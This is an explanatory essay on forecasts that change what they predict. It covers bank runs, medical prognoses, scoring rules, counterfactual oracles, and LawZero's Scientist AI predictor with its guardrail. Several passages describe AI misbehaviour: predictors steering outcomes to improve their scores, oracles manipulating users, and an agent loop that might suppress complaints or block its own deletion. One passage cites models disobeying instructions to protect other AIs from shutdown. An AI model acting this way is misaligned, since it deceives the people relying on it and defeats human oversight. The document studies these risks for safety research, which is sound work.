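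Let f(p) be the chance of an event once people have seen a forecast of p and responded to it. A *fixed point* is a forecast for which f(p) = p, so it is still accurate after publication. If raising the forecast by one point always moves the true chance by, say, half a point or less, there is exactly one fixed point. In other cases there may be none. Suppose the chance of a serious epidemic is 20 percent with schools closed and 80 percent with them open, and the government closes schools whenever the forecast is 50 percent or more. Any forecast of 50 percent or more then makes the true chance 20 percent, and any lower forecast makes it 80 percent, so no published forecast is accurate.

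The hardest case for anyone who wants to separate prediction from value judgment is the one with several fixed points.

### Three accurate forecasts of a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Depositors read it before deciding whether to take their money out. The chance of a run after publication is

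f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so each of those forecasts would prove accurate. The table shows some other forecasts for comparison. The quadratic score in the last column is one minus twice the expected squared error, so higher is better.

| Published chance of a run | True chance after publication | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
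| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.623 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 80% | 82.1% | 0.705 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The forecasts of 10 and 90 percent have the same score, and they would also tie under log loss or any other rule that treats a run and no run alike. If the newspaper covered 100 banks like this one, publishing 10 percent for all of them would lead to about 10 runs and publishing 90 percent would lead to about 90, so its calibration would be perfect either way. Even if the AI knew everything about the bank and its depositors, it could not determine from that knowledge alone which number to publish.

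The choice between the two forecasts has to rest on something other than accuracy. If an editor publishes 10 percent because she wants the bank to survive, her forecast fails the test for hidden value judgments, because an editor who had bet against the bank could publish 90 percent on the same evidence. Neither editor would have said anything false. An editor who chose by coin toss would pass the test, but half the time she would publish 90 percent, and the bank would then probably fail.

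How often this happens depends on how strongly people respond to forecasts. Several fixed points can exist only if, somewhere in the range, raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the true chance by at least one point. In this example, it raises the true chance by about 1.2 points when the forecast is around 60 percent. Few forecasts have that much influence, and a fraud detector examining a payment made an hour ago can't affect whether the payment was honest. Forecasts about bank runs, share prices or elections might have enough influence, especially if nearly everyone gets them from the same source.

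### Why a good score rewards influence

The 60 percent forecast is as accurate as the other two fixed points but scores much worse, because an event with a 60 percent chance is harder to predict than one with a chance of 10 or 90 percent. A forecaster who wants a high score therefore has a reason to make the world more predictable. In the bank example, she would score best by announcing that a run is certain. This overstates the risk by about 5 percentage points, but it frightens so many depositors that a run almost always follows.

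The problem remains even when there is only one fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin, which also works for a borrower. If p is the lender's forecast of default, the true chance of default might be 0.7 + 0.2 × (p − 0.5), because a higher forecast brings a higher interest rate. The only fixed point is 75 percent, where the expected squared error is 0.1875. But a forecast of 83.3 percent raises the true chance to 76.7 percent and lowers the expected squared error to 0.1833. The lender's model therefore scores better by overstating the risk, which causes a few extra defaults.

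Squared error shares this problem with every other strictly proper scoring rule. Proper scoring rules guarantee that an honest report gets the best expected score only when the report doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases in which the only fixed point does not get the best expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect the world, the report with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of 0 and 100 percent.

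They also show that, for squared error and an event that either happens or doesn't, the best-scoring report differs from the truth by at most the strength of the forecast's influence multiplied by the report's distance from 50 percent. For the borrower, this limit is 0.2 × 33.3, or 6.7 points, which equals the gap between the reported 83.3 percent and the true 76.7 percent. In 948 random examples with five possible outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.10.

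When there are only two possible outcomes, a developer can make the error as small as she likes through her choice of scoring rule, but the rule must penalize the same inaccuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Suppose changing the forecast by one percentage point can move the true chance by up to one point, and she wants the error to stay below one point. The rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct then penalizes a given inaccuracy about 4,000 times as heavily near 67 percent as near 50 percent. A model trained this way might be very inaccurate when making forecasts near 50 percent. The researchers prove that every rule with the same guarantee has a similar defect.

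The special rule also gives the best score to the fixed point that assigns the highest probability to whichever outcome the developer listed first. She might choose that order without considering the depositors. In the bank example, the best-scoring forecast of a run is close to 90 percent if she listed "run" first and close to 10 percent if she listed "no run" first.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error in a forecaster's report arbitrarily small. There are always different forecasts that would earn the same score if they were true, and shading her report from one toward another lowers her score very little. If the change in her report also makes the outcome more predictable, her score rises overall.

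Forecasters who can influence an event sometimes have a reason to understate its probability instead of exaggerating it. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers an election in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home and makes the result closer. A forecaster who wants a good score should then understate the favourite's chances. Chan proposes paying forecasters a flat fee and penalising them when an audit finds that they misreported, but sees no obvious way to penalise an algorithm this way. Chan also doubts that "manipulation" is always the right word. If every possible forecast would change the probability, the forecaster can't avoid influencing the event, and Chan asks which influence would be best for the user.

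Ordinary training on historical data gives a model no reason to influence outcomes through its predictions, because nothing it predicts can change the past. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways the incentive could return. A model might learn to search possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. Selection among models could also favor influence. If a company runs ten forecasting models for a year and keeps the one with the best record, it may be selecting for influence without knowing it.

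### Retraining until the forecast fits

Developers usually respond to a drop in accuracy by retraining the model on newer data. Suppose the lender started without a model and treated every such borrower as a 50 percent risk. 70 percent defaulted, so the first model trained on its records predicts 70 percent. The lender raises interest rates in response, and 74 percent default. The second model predicts 74 percent, the default rate rises to 74.8 percent, and within a few more rounds the prediction and the default rate both settle at 75 percent.

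Perdomo and colleagues call the 75 percent forecast *performatively stable* because it is the best forecast for the data it helps to produce, so further retraining won't change it. They call the 83.3 percent forecast *performatively optimal* because it has the lowest error once its own effect is included. They prove that retraining reaches a stable forecast if the loss function is suitably curved and smooth and the data do not respond too strongly to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle on a forecast. When the forecast's influence is weak enough, the stable and optimal forecasts are close together.

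Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stability because, for a probability forecast, a stable report is a fixed point, and the model has not picked it to achieve anything. They show that prediction market prices also tend to end up near a fixed point if no single trader has much influence.

But the choice among fixed points matters just as much when the model is retrained. If the newspaper's first forecast is 50 percent, the true chance is 47.6 percent, the next forecast falls to match, and the series drifts down to 10 percent. If the first forecast is 65 percent, the series climbs to 90. By shifting the first forecast, a false rumour in the week the newspaper launched its service could decide whether the bank survives, which matters to the depositors even though no one's values influenced the forecast.

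Stability does not even guarantee low error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which methods that look for a stable model settle on the model with the largest error, once its influence on outcomes is counted. Nobody who looked only at the resulting data would notice, because the data a stable model produces cannot show that the model is suboptimal, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025).

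### Patients who do as badly as predicted

In medicine, a forecast can influence whether a patient gets treatment, and so whether she lives. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people dying of cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive six months and treats only those with the best prospects. It therefore withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, which are more dangerous, even though these tumours respond better to it.

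Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and the hospital used to treat them all.

| | Survive with treatment | Survive without it | Survivors before the model | Survivors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 80% | 80% | 80 | 80 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% | 50 | 30 |

The new policy leads to 20 more deaths, and patients with slow-growing tumours still get a treatment that doesn't help them. Yet the model seems to get better at ranking patients. Its area under the ROC curve rises from 0.66 to 0.75 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened.

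A calibration check would catch this at first, because the model predicted 50 percent survival for the second group and only 30 percent survived. If the hospital then retrains the model, it will predict 30 percent, which will be correct as long as the policy lasts. If the hospital treats everyone whose predicted survival is above 40 percent, a forecast of 50 percent leads to treatment and 50 percent survive, while a forecast of 30 percent leads to no treatment and 30 percent survive. Both forecasts are fixed points, like the two for the bank. The hospital's records will therefore support whichever policy it already follows, whether that is treating these patients or not.

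Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in a setting where the old policy treated everyone or no one, a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has been useless for treatment decisions. If the model had changed who got treated, and the treatment made a difference, survival would have changed and the old predictions would now be wrong. A good model may therefore look less accurate with use. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 20 percent risk of a heart attack, their doctors prescribe statins, and only 12 percent have one. A hospital that withdrew models when they lost accuracy would withdraw this one, even though it had helped prevent heart attacks.

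The evidence consists of proofs and simulations, so it doesn't show how many patients such models have harmed. The simulations suggest that the harmful pattern can occur without unusual treatment effects. In practice, doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid burdening patients who seem unlikely to benefit from treatment.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar problem with a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10 percent. If the rule excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may get worse, and nobody will find out whether better machines could now save them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prediction can keep doctors from learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. If they withdraw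 treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, they can't tell that case from one in which treatment would have worked.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Both steps would help a model learn, but such patients may be scarce once most doctors trust it. The table above suggests a more direct remedy, which is to predict survival twice for each patient, with treatment and without. If one patient's predicted chance of survival was 50 percent with treatment and 30 percent without, and another's was 80 percent either way, a doctor would see that treatment improves only the first patient's chances and would not treat the second instead.

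### One predictor for opposing goals

Predicting the result of each possible decision would also help people who want different things. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) distinguish *forecasting*, where the goal is to be right, from *steering*, where the goal is a good outcome. American schools use early warning systems to find students who may not graduate. If the school helps those students and they graduate, the warnings look mistaken even though the system served its purpose.

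Suppose the school can label a student "at risk" or "on track". If it labels him "at risk", he gets a tutor and has a 70 percent chance of graduating. If it labels him "on track", he gets no tutor and has a 60 percent chance. The best label depends on the goal.

| Goal | "At risk" | "On track" | Better label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student graduates | 70% | 60% | At risk |
| The label proves correct | 30% | 60% | On track |
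| Lowest expected loss, if failing to graduate costs 10 and a tutor costs 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 | On track |

Anyone who knows the two probabilities can work out the best label for their own goal. Kim and Perdomo extend the omnipredictor, which lets users choose their loss function after training, to predictions that affect outcomes. Their *performative omnipredictor* estimates the chance of the outcome for each person under each possible decision. The estimates are accurate enough that, for any goal in a large family, users can calculate a decision rule that does nearly as well as the best rule in a chosen class. The family can include opposite goals, such as raising and lowering the graduation rate. Kim and Perdomo prove that such a predictor exists and can be simple even when the process that determines who graduates is complicated.

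This preserves much of the division of labour, because the developer doesn't need to know what the school wants. But to learn the predictor by Kim and Perdomo's method, she needs data in which people received decisions at random. Someone has to accept that some students who would have benefited from a tutor won't get one, so that later predictions are better. The method also assumes that decisions don't change which students there are or what their records say, so it doesn't cover cases where people alter their behaviour to get a better score. It is also hard to see how anyone could use it for the bank, since the forecast is about a single bank and nobody can rerun events with a different forecast.

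### Predictors that compete

A predictor optimized for its score can sometimes do better by giving a false conditional forecast. In an example that Hudson takes from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, a hospital must choose between treatment A, which works half the time, and treatment B, which works a quarter of the time. It asks a predictor about both, gives the treatment with the better forecast, and scores the predictor by minus its log loss. If the predictor is honest, the hospital chooses A and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If the predictor instead claims that A works only 20 percent of the time, the hospital chooses B, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because B's outcome is easier to predict. The hospital never tries A, so it doesn't discover that the forecast was false.

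Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that with a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best to her. Later researchers found ways around the result, each with a drawback. The decision-maker can choose at random, with some chance of picking each action, but she must then sometimes take an action she expects to be terrible. Or she can reward the predictor in proportion to how good the outcome is for her, but this requires her to write down her utility function, which the division of labour was supposed to make unnecessary.

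Hudson's solution is to use two predictors and reward each with its own score minus the other's. An easily predicted outcome then raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains by steering the hospital toward it. Suppose one predictor gives A a 20 percent chance, the other gives an honest forecast of 50 percent, and the hospital acts on the more favourable forecast. The hospital chooses A, and the dishonest predictor's expected score is 0.22 lower than the other's. If both forecast 20 percent, either can raise its expected reward by 0.22 by switching to the honest forecast. Exaggerating B's chances also lowers a predictor's expected reward. If one predictor gives B a 60 percent chance and the other gives it 25 percent, the hospital chooses B, and the first predictor's expected score is 0.25 lower than the second's.

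Hudson proves that when both predictors know the true probabilities, the hospital takes its preferred action and gets an honest forecast for it, and that only this kind of zero-sum competition can achieve that result. In a toy environment, training on the zero-sum score also removed manipulation that models had already learned. The guarantee is weaker in practice because real predictors will each lack different information. Forecasts for the actions not taken need not be exactly honest.

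Of the proposals so far, this comes closest to what supporters of the division of labour have in mind. The hospital never tells the predictors what it wants, and it chooses by its own preferences without having to spell them out in advance, though it still has to decide which actions to ask about. The method also assumes that forecasts affect the world only through the hospital's choice, which wouldn't be true if patients also read them and acted out of fear.

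### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Another approach is to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, a question-answering AI that gets a reward only when nobody sees its answer. Most of the time, the system shuts down with no reward before people read its answer. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the answer and scores it against what happens. The oracle can't increase its reward by influencing readers, so it does best to report what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer.

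Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a forecast, the company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what companies would make if nobody saw the forecast. But when people saw a forecast of 6 for a company that would otherwise have made 6, the company made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

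Whether 6 is the right answer depends on what the reader wants. An investor would want to know about the 7.8, but for warnings the counterfactual answer is usually better. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want self-defeating predictions. In the school-closure example, no published forecast could be accurate, but a counterfactual oracle could report an 80 percent chance of an epidemic if nobody heard the warning. The government would then close the schools to prevent one.

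The design replaces a hidden choice among fixed points with an open choice of baseline, in which someone decides that the world without a forecast is the one worth describing. When the machine hides an answer, people have to manage without it, and Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that they must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. If the machine hides one warning in a hundred, people get no warning of one epidemic in a hundred. Deciding how often to accept that in return for better-trained warnings is a value judgment. The oracle also can't predict much about whether a new drug works unless someone is willing to test the drug whenever the answer is hidden.

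### Who chooses among accurate forecasts?

LawZero proposes having the predictor describe the effects of each possible forecast and having something else choose which forecast to release. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes this design, called Scientist AI, in which training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. The predictor must still be able to predict those effects. It treats releasing a forecast as an intervention in the world, like giving a drug, and answers questions such as "how likely is a run if the system announces 30 percent?"

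A separate program, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, then searches for a fixed point, meaning a forecast that the predictor would still give after taking its release into account. If there are several, the scaffold must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted chance of a specified harm. If there are none, it can release the forecast that comes closest to being a fixed point. In the school-closure example, that forecast would be 50 percent, which would cause the schools to close and would be 30 points too high.

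In the bank example, the predictor supplies the function f(p), which passes the test for hidden value judgments. The chance of a run after an announcement of 30 percent is 24.6 percent whether or not anyone wants the bank to survive. The value judgment enters when the scaffold chooses to announce 10 percent rather than 90, using a rule that outsiders can read and dispute. This is an improvement on a model that makes the choice through its scoring rule or its first week of data.

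Someone still has to write the rule. Bengio and colleagues say that people must decide what counts as harm, and that they don't settle this "very difficult normative question". If harm means a run this month, the rule favours 10 percent. If the bank is secretly insolvent, a run now might do less damage than a larger collapse next year, so a regulator who counted losses over ten years might prefer 90 percent. Small depositors who could get their savings out early might want something different.

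Looking only at fixed points also reflects a preference for honesty. An editor who cared only about preventing a run would announce a 0 percent chance, which is false but lowers the true chance to 8.1 percent. Over 1,000 such banks, honest forecasts of 10 percent would lead to about 19 more runs. Most people would probably accept the additional runs to have a newspaper they can believe, and depositors who found out about the false forecasts would stop responding to them in the same way. But anyone who insists on accuracy here is judging how much it matters compared with preventing 19 runs.

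The scaffold can also withhold a forecast if releasing it would raise the chance of harm too much. Bengio and colleagues assume that silence is the cautious choice, and acknowledge that cases where it isn't need separate analysis. One such case is a newspaper that has published a figure for the bank every Monday for years. If the figure is missing one week, depositors may take that as worse news than any number the paper could have printed.

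Even if the predictor published its whole table and let the public make up its own mind, the table would itself be a forecast that could affect the bank. Depositors who read that the bank is safe if they all see "10 percent" and will fail if they all see "90 percent" may well withdraw their money before anyone else does, and the table doesn't cover what happens then. The predictor could make a new table that included the effect of publishing the first, but the new table would have the same problem.

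## Oracle AI, tool AI and predictors without goals

Bengio and colleagues call the predictor in Scientist AI "disinterested" because its training gives it no incentive to influence events through its forecasts. They are claiming that the predictor has no goals, so it never picks an answer for the sake of its effects. This claim about goals neither implies nor follows from the claim that the predictor's answers involve no value judgments.

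The child-protection model that forecast separations was a formula with 280 variables and no goals, but its scores still depended on somebody's choice of what to predict. Conversely, a newspaper editor may badly want a bank to survive and still publish exactly the chance of a run that her evidence supports. For safety, it matters more that a predictor has no goals, since a machine without goals has no reason to deceive anyone. Leaving prediction to machines and value judgments to people also requires predictions that don't depend on value judgments, because people with different values have to be able to use the same answers.

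### Oracles and tools

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published *Thinking Inside the Box*, the best-known early study of oracle AI. They asked whether a machine far more intelligent than people would be safe if it could only answer questions, and concluded that it might be safer than a machine free to act but could still be dangerous. People act on the answers, so an oracle with goals of its own could choose answers that served those goals. Much of the paper therefore compares ways to confine such a machine and shape its motives. Bengio and colleagues describe this line of work as trying to contain a superintelligence that already exists. They would rather train the predictor inside the box from the start, so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

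In the same year, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a different approach, tool AI. He criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the distinction between tools and agents. His example of a tool, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it tries to maximise. As LessWrong's *Tool AI* explains, it shows the driver a route but does not drive the car.

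Karnofsky wrote out the difference between a tool and an agent as two short programs. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays the calculation, including the action's likely results and the next-best actions, and a person decides what to do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied that displaying the calculation is much harder than it sounds. Google Maps can rank routes because nearly every driver wants to arrive soon. But suppose a minister asks a tool for a plan to end a famine. There are more possible plans than anyone could read, and each has countless consequences. The tool needs a criterion for what she wants in order to choose which ten plans, and which of their consequences, to show her. If the criterion leaves out something she cares about, the tool may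 rank a plan that ruins it first and omit the damage from its summary. Dan's surgeon had the same problem with 1,200 probabilities, although someone had already listed the treatments.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs would not stay tools for long. One reason is commercial pressure, since having a person approve every step slows the work down and competitors can do without that approval. The other is that agents should learn better. A system that chooses which data to examine, what to calculate next and which experiment to run will learn more than one that takes whatever people give it, so an agent may end up better even at prediction. Gwern also warned that an oracle might get its users to ask easy, useless questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict.

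### The old arguments and the agents of 2026

Gwern's commercial argument has held up well. Companies now compete to build agents that write and run code, use websites and finish long tasks on their own. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio attributes the rapid improvement in these abilities partly to the commercial value of automating human work. Even LawZero has moved in this direction. Bengio said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the world is demanding agents, and that LawZero's next step after a non-agentic predictor is an agent with similar safety guarantees.

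The argument about learning has been only partly right so far. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, recalled that models from a year or two earlier knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page, and that companies had to give them a lot of extra training before they could act usefully. Yet those models had learned most of what they knew by predicting text, without acting. Bengio expects a predictor to learn practical skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next.

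Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents looks weaker when used to classify models. The same language model can answer a question in a chat window or carry out its own answer, if it has a short program around it and permission to use a computer. Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, the actions open to a system. For example, a scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.

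Limiting what a system can do does not show that it has no goals. Bengio argues on 80,000 Hours that language models pick up goals nobody chose, partly by imitating people, who want to survive and protect others like themselves, and partly through rewards for pleasing users. He cites experiments in which models disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown. A model with such goals would still have them if it could only display text. Text can also be persuasive, and an AI moved opinions more than the elite debaters did.

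Yudkowsky's point about ranking still stands. An agent asked to tidy an inbox needs some criterion for what to delete. In 2012 it was hard to see where a machine would get one. Current models learn much of this criterion from ordinary text and human ratings, so users rarely need to explain that they want to keep their tax records. This makes the rankings more useful, but also makes it easier to forget that they depend on a judgment about what the user wants.

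### Turning a predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues introduced Scientist AI in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They warned that somebody could turn it into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and feeding it the result of each action, which takes very little code.

Suppose a hospital manager wants fewer than 100 people on a waiting list by December. She writes a program that does the following:

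1. List some possible actions.
2. For each one, ask the predictor how likely the list is to be under 100 by December if the hospital takes that action.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add what happened to the evidence, and return to step 1.

In the first round, the predictor gives these answers, where "harm" means that a patient misses treatment she needed.

| Action | Target met | Target met without harm | Harm |
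|---|---|---|---|
| Ring every patient to check who still needs an appointment | 35% | 35% | 1% |
| Open weekend clinics | 55% | 54% | 2% |
| Remove everyone who doesn't answer a letter | 90% | 58% | 40% |

The program removes everyone who doesn't answer. If patients then complain to a newspaper and the hospital's board considers reversing the policy, in the next round the program takes this into account and does whatever now makes the target most likely to be met, which might include making it harder to complain. The predictor has only estimated probabilities, and each estimate may be correct, though the program looks determined and resourceful from outside. The estimates would be the same if the manager didn't care about waiting lists. She made the value judgment when she wrote the target and told the program to choose by that alone.

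Bengio suggests asking for the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. The third column of the example gives this probability. A program that chooses by this number still removes everyone who doesn't answer, because that action scores 58 percent and the next best scores 54. This rule treats a short list with an injured patient as exactly as bad as a long list with none. A manager who disagrees could exclude any action with more than a 5 percent chance of harm, which would make the weekend clinics the best choice, but she would have to justify the 5 percent limit.

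In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Raymond D objected that the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. Anyone could train a program to classify chess moves by quality, and labeling its outputs "moves" would be enough to make it an agent. Someone defending the general approach replied that powerful agents are worrying because training selects their outputs for causing certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. An oracle's outputs depend on what is true, so the results vary with how people respond to them.

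Both seem right, one about the predictor alone and the other about the predictor combined with the program. If the manager deletes her program, the predictor will do nothing to stop her. But the program and the predictor together might stop her, if the program can list ways to prevent its own deletion and the predictor correctly predicts that they would help to meet the target. The defender accepted that a feedback loop around an oracle could in principle produce dangerous agency as easily as long-horizon reinforcement learning (training that rewards results achieved over many steps).

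### Learning from what people said

Scientist AI starts from a problem with ordinary training text. People write to persuade, entertain or get something done, and what they write is often false. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a model trained directly on this text learns how people pursue their goals as well as facts about the world. But even a false statement, such as Ptolemy's claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth, is evidence that a particular person made it at a particular time.

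LawZero therefore plans to rewrite the training data, a step it calls *contextualization*. Most text becomes a record that a named source said something, and only measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs go in as facts. The predictor then has to explain why each source said what it did. One explanation it must always consider is that the claim is true, so it has to estimate how likely that is, even on subjects where nobody has recorded any facts.

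Suppose a new drug has a 30 percent chance of working, and its manufacturer announces that it works. The manufacturer would say so 95 percent of the time if the drug worked and 80 percent of the time if it didn't. The announcement raises the probability only to 34 percent, and a thousand websites that copy it add no evidence. An independent trial then reports success, which is five times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, and the probability rises to 72 percent. A model that only imitated text might have learned from the websites to say that the drug works.

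The target of this training is a *Bayesian posterior*, the probability of a statement after updating a starting set of beliefs, the *prior*, on all the data:

P(statement | question's context, data)

The prior gives more weight to explanations with short descriptions. LawZero requires a loss function that is zero only when the predictor matches the posterior on every question. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor "honest", meaning it has no strategy. It can still be wrong if the data or the prior is poor.

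A second component, the generator, proposes hypotheses and chains of reasoning, and the predictor assigns probabilities to them. Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the generator to be neutral, because the predictor checks its output, much as a mathematician can check a proof without trusting its author.

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, admits that the predictor might not output everything it could infer, but claims that with enough data and computing power, people could trust its high-confidence answers. Whether harm will occur is rarely certain, so Bengio would instead ask the predictor whether the probability of harm is between, say, 90 and 95 percent, which has a definite answer given the data and the prior.

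### Training without consequences

A predictor that understands people could learn to manipulate them if training rewarded the results. Bengio says on 80,000 Hours that earlier writers on oracles assumed a system trained by reinforcement to make good predictions for ever. Such a system would have a reason to lie now if lying brought it more computing power later, or if it made the world easier to predict. (In Bengio's extreme example, it gets people to kill each other.)

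LawZero proposes *consequence invariance*, the requirement that training never reward a predictor for the effects of its predictions on the world. Developers therefore can't use reinforcement learning from real-world results, or choose between versions of the predictor by how accurate their forecasts were after release. Later observations of a forecast's effects can still go into the data for a new training run, where they count as evidence like any other.

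Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. When possible futures share the same past and are indistinguishable under the prior, swapping them changes a consequence-invariant predictor's answers only by exchanging the labels.

They illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. In a simplified version, the marker moves right with whatever probability the predictor announces, between 25 and 75 percent. Any forecast in that range is accurate, so a predictor with a goal could steer the marker. The definition prevents most steering by requiring forecasts to treat left and right as mirror images. A predictor that forecasts a 60 percent chance of a move right from position 3 must forecast 40 percent from position −3. A predictor whose goal is to bring the marker to position 5 would forecast 75 percent from both positions, which breaks the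 rule. But a predictor whose goal is to bring it to zero would forecast 25 percent from position 3 and 75 percent from −3, which the rule allows.

Bengio and colleagues point out that the definition therefore permits some steering. They add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which they do not analyse. They also admit that it is hard to certify from a system's behaviour that its training met the requirement. LawZero's rules cover only its own training, so customers who keep whichever forecasting service has the best record could still end up favouring services whose forecasts influence outcomes.

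### The guardrail

Before the system releases an answer, the scaffold asks the predictor how likely a specified harm is if the system releases the answer and how likely it is if the system withholds it. It then compares the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), and withholds the answer if

log-odds(harm | release) − log-odds(harm | withhold) ≥ α

People choose the threshold α. The guardrail can also check another company's agent by applying the same test to each action the agent proposes. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the predictor to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

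Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guardrail is "a kind of agentic thing", because it makes a decision and has the goal of avoiding dangerous actions. That description seems fair, since the predictor supplies two probabilities and the guardrail acts on a judgment about how to compare them.

The comparison involves more than the choice of α. Suppose α is 0.5.

| Chance of harm if withheld | If released | Extra harms per 100,000 such answers | Increase in log-odds | Result |
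|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 100 | 0.69 | Withheld |
| 30% | 40% | 10,000 | 0.44 | Released |

The guardrail blocks the answer that causes fewer extra harms. Log-odds make sense for rare catastrophes, where doubling a tiny risk is alarming. Someone who cared about the number of people harmed would subtract the probabilities instead, and would block the second answer first. The formula also replaces probabilities very close to 0 or 1 with a fixed minimum or maximum to keep the log-odds finite, so whoever sets the minimum decides which small risks the guardrail ignores. Each of these choices changes what the system does without changing the predictor's output.

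Small risks can also accumulate. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the effects add up, a risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 69 percent, although every answer was far below the threshold. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit on the total risk over a whole period of use. Checking answers one at a time doesn't guarantee that the total stays below this limit, so they treat that as a separate assumption, which developers would have to check for each use. One option they mention is a risk budget that each release partly uses up.

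### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

A predictor that matched the posterior exactly would have no hidden goals, on LawZero's account, but real training stops short of that. Bengio and colleagues want to show that it is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor on the way. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than the limit for the whole period of use. Their theorem states that, at any point in training,

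P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most R times C. R comes from sorting predictors into narrow bands by their loss, so that those in the same band fit the target about equally well. It is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when developers pick the networks' starting weights at random. C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

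They expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many mistakes that fit together. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 bad replies to each. If 1 percent of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

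They present that number only as an illustration, because the theorem does not assume that mistakes are independent, and in practice the mistakes may not be. If 1 percent of predictors had learned that agreeing with a patient's delusions calms him, that one false belief could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and the share would be closer to 1 percent.

The rarity of dangerous predictors does not offer much protection on its own either. In a talk, Bengio illustrates this with Go. If a random player has a 1 percent chance of finding each good move and needs 100 of them to win, the chance of winning is 10 to the power of −200. Yet Go programs win, because their training rewards winning. The argument therefore depends on C being small, meaning that nothing in the training favours dangerous predictors, even by accident. Consequence invariance makes this more plausible by removing the obvious reward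 for such predictors, but Bengio and colleagues only argue that C is small and do not prove it.

They also say that nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Testers could search for dangerous predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it. The theorem assumes that developers train the predictor from scratch, whereas LawZero's early guardrail may be an existing language model with further training. Bengio accepts that this loses the mathematical guarantee but expects the guardrail to work well enough.

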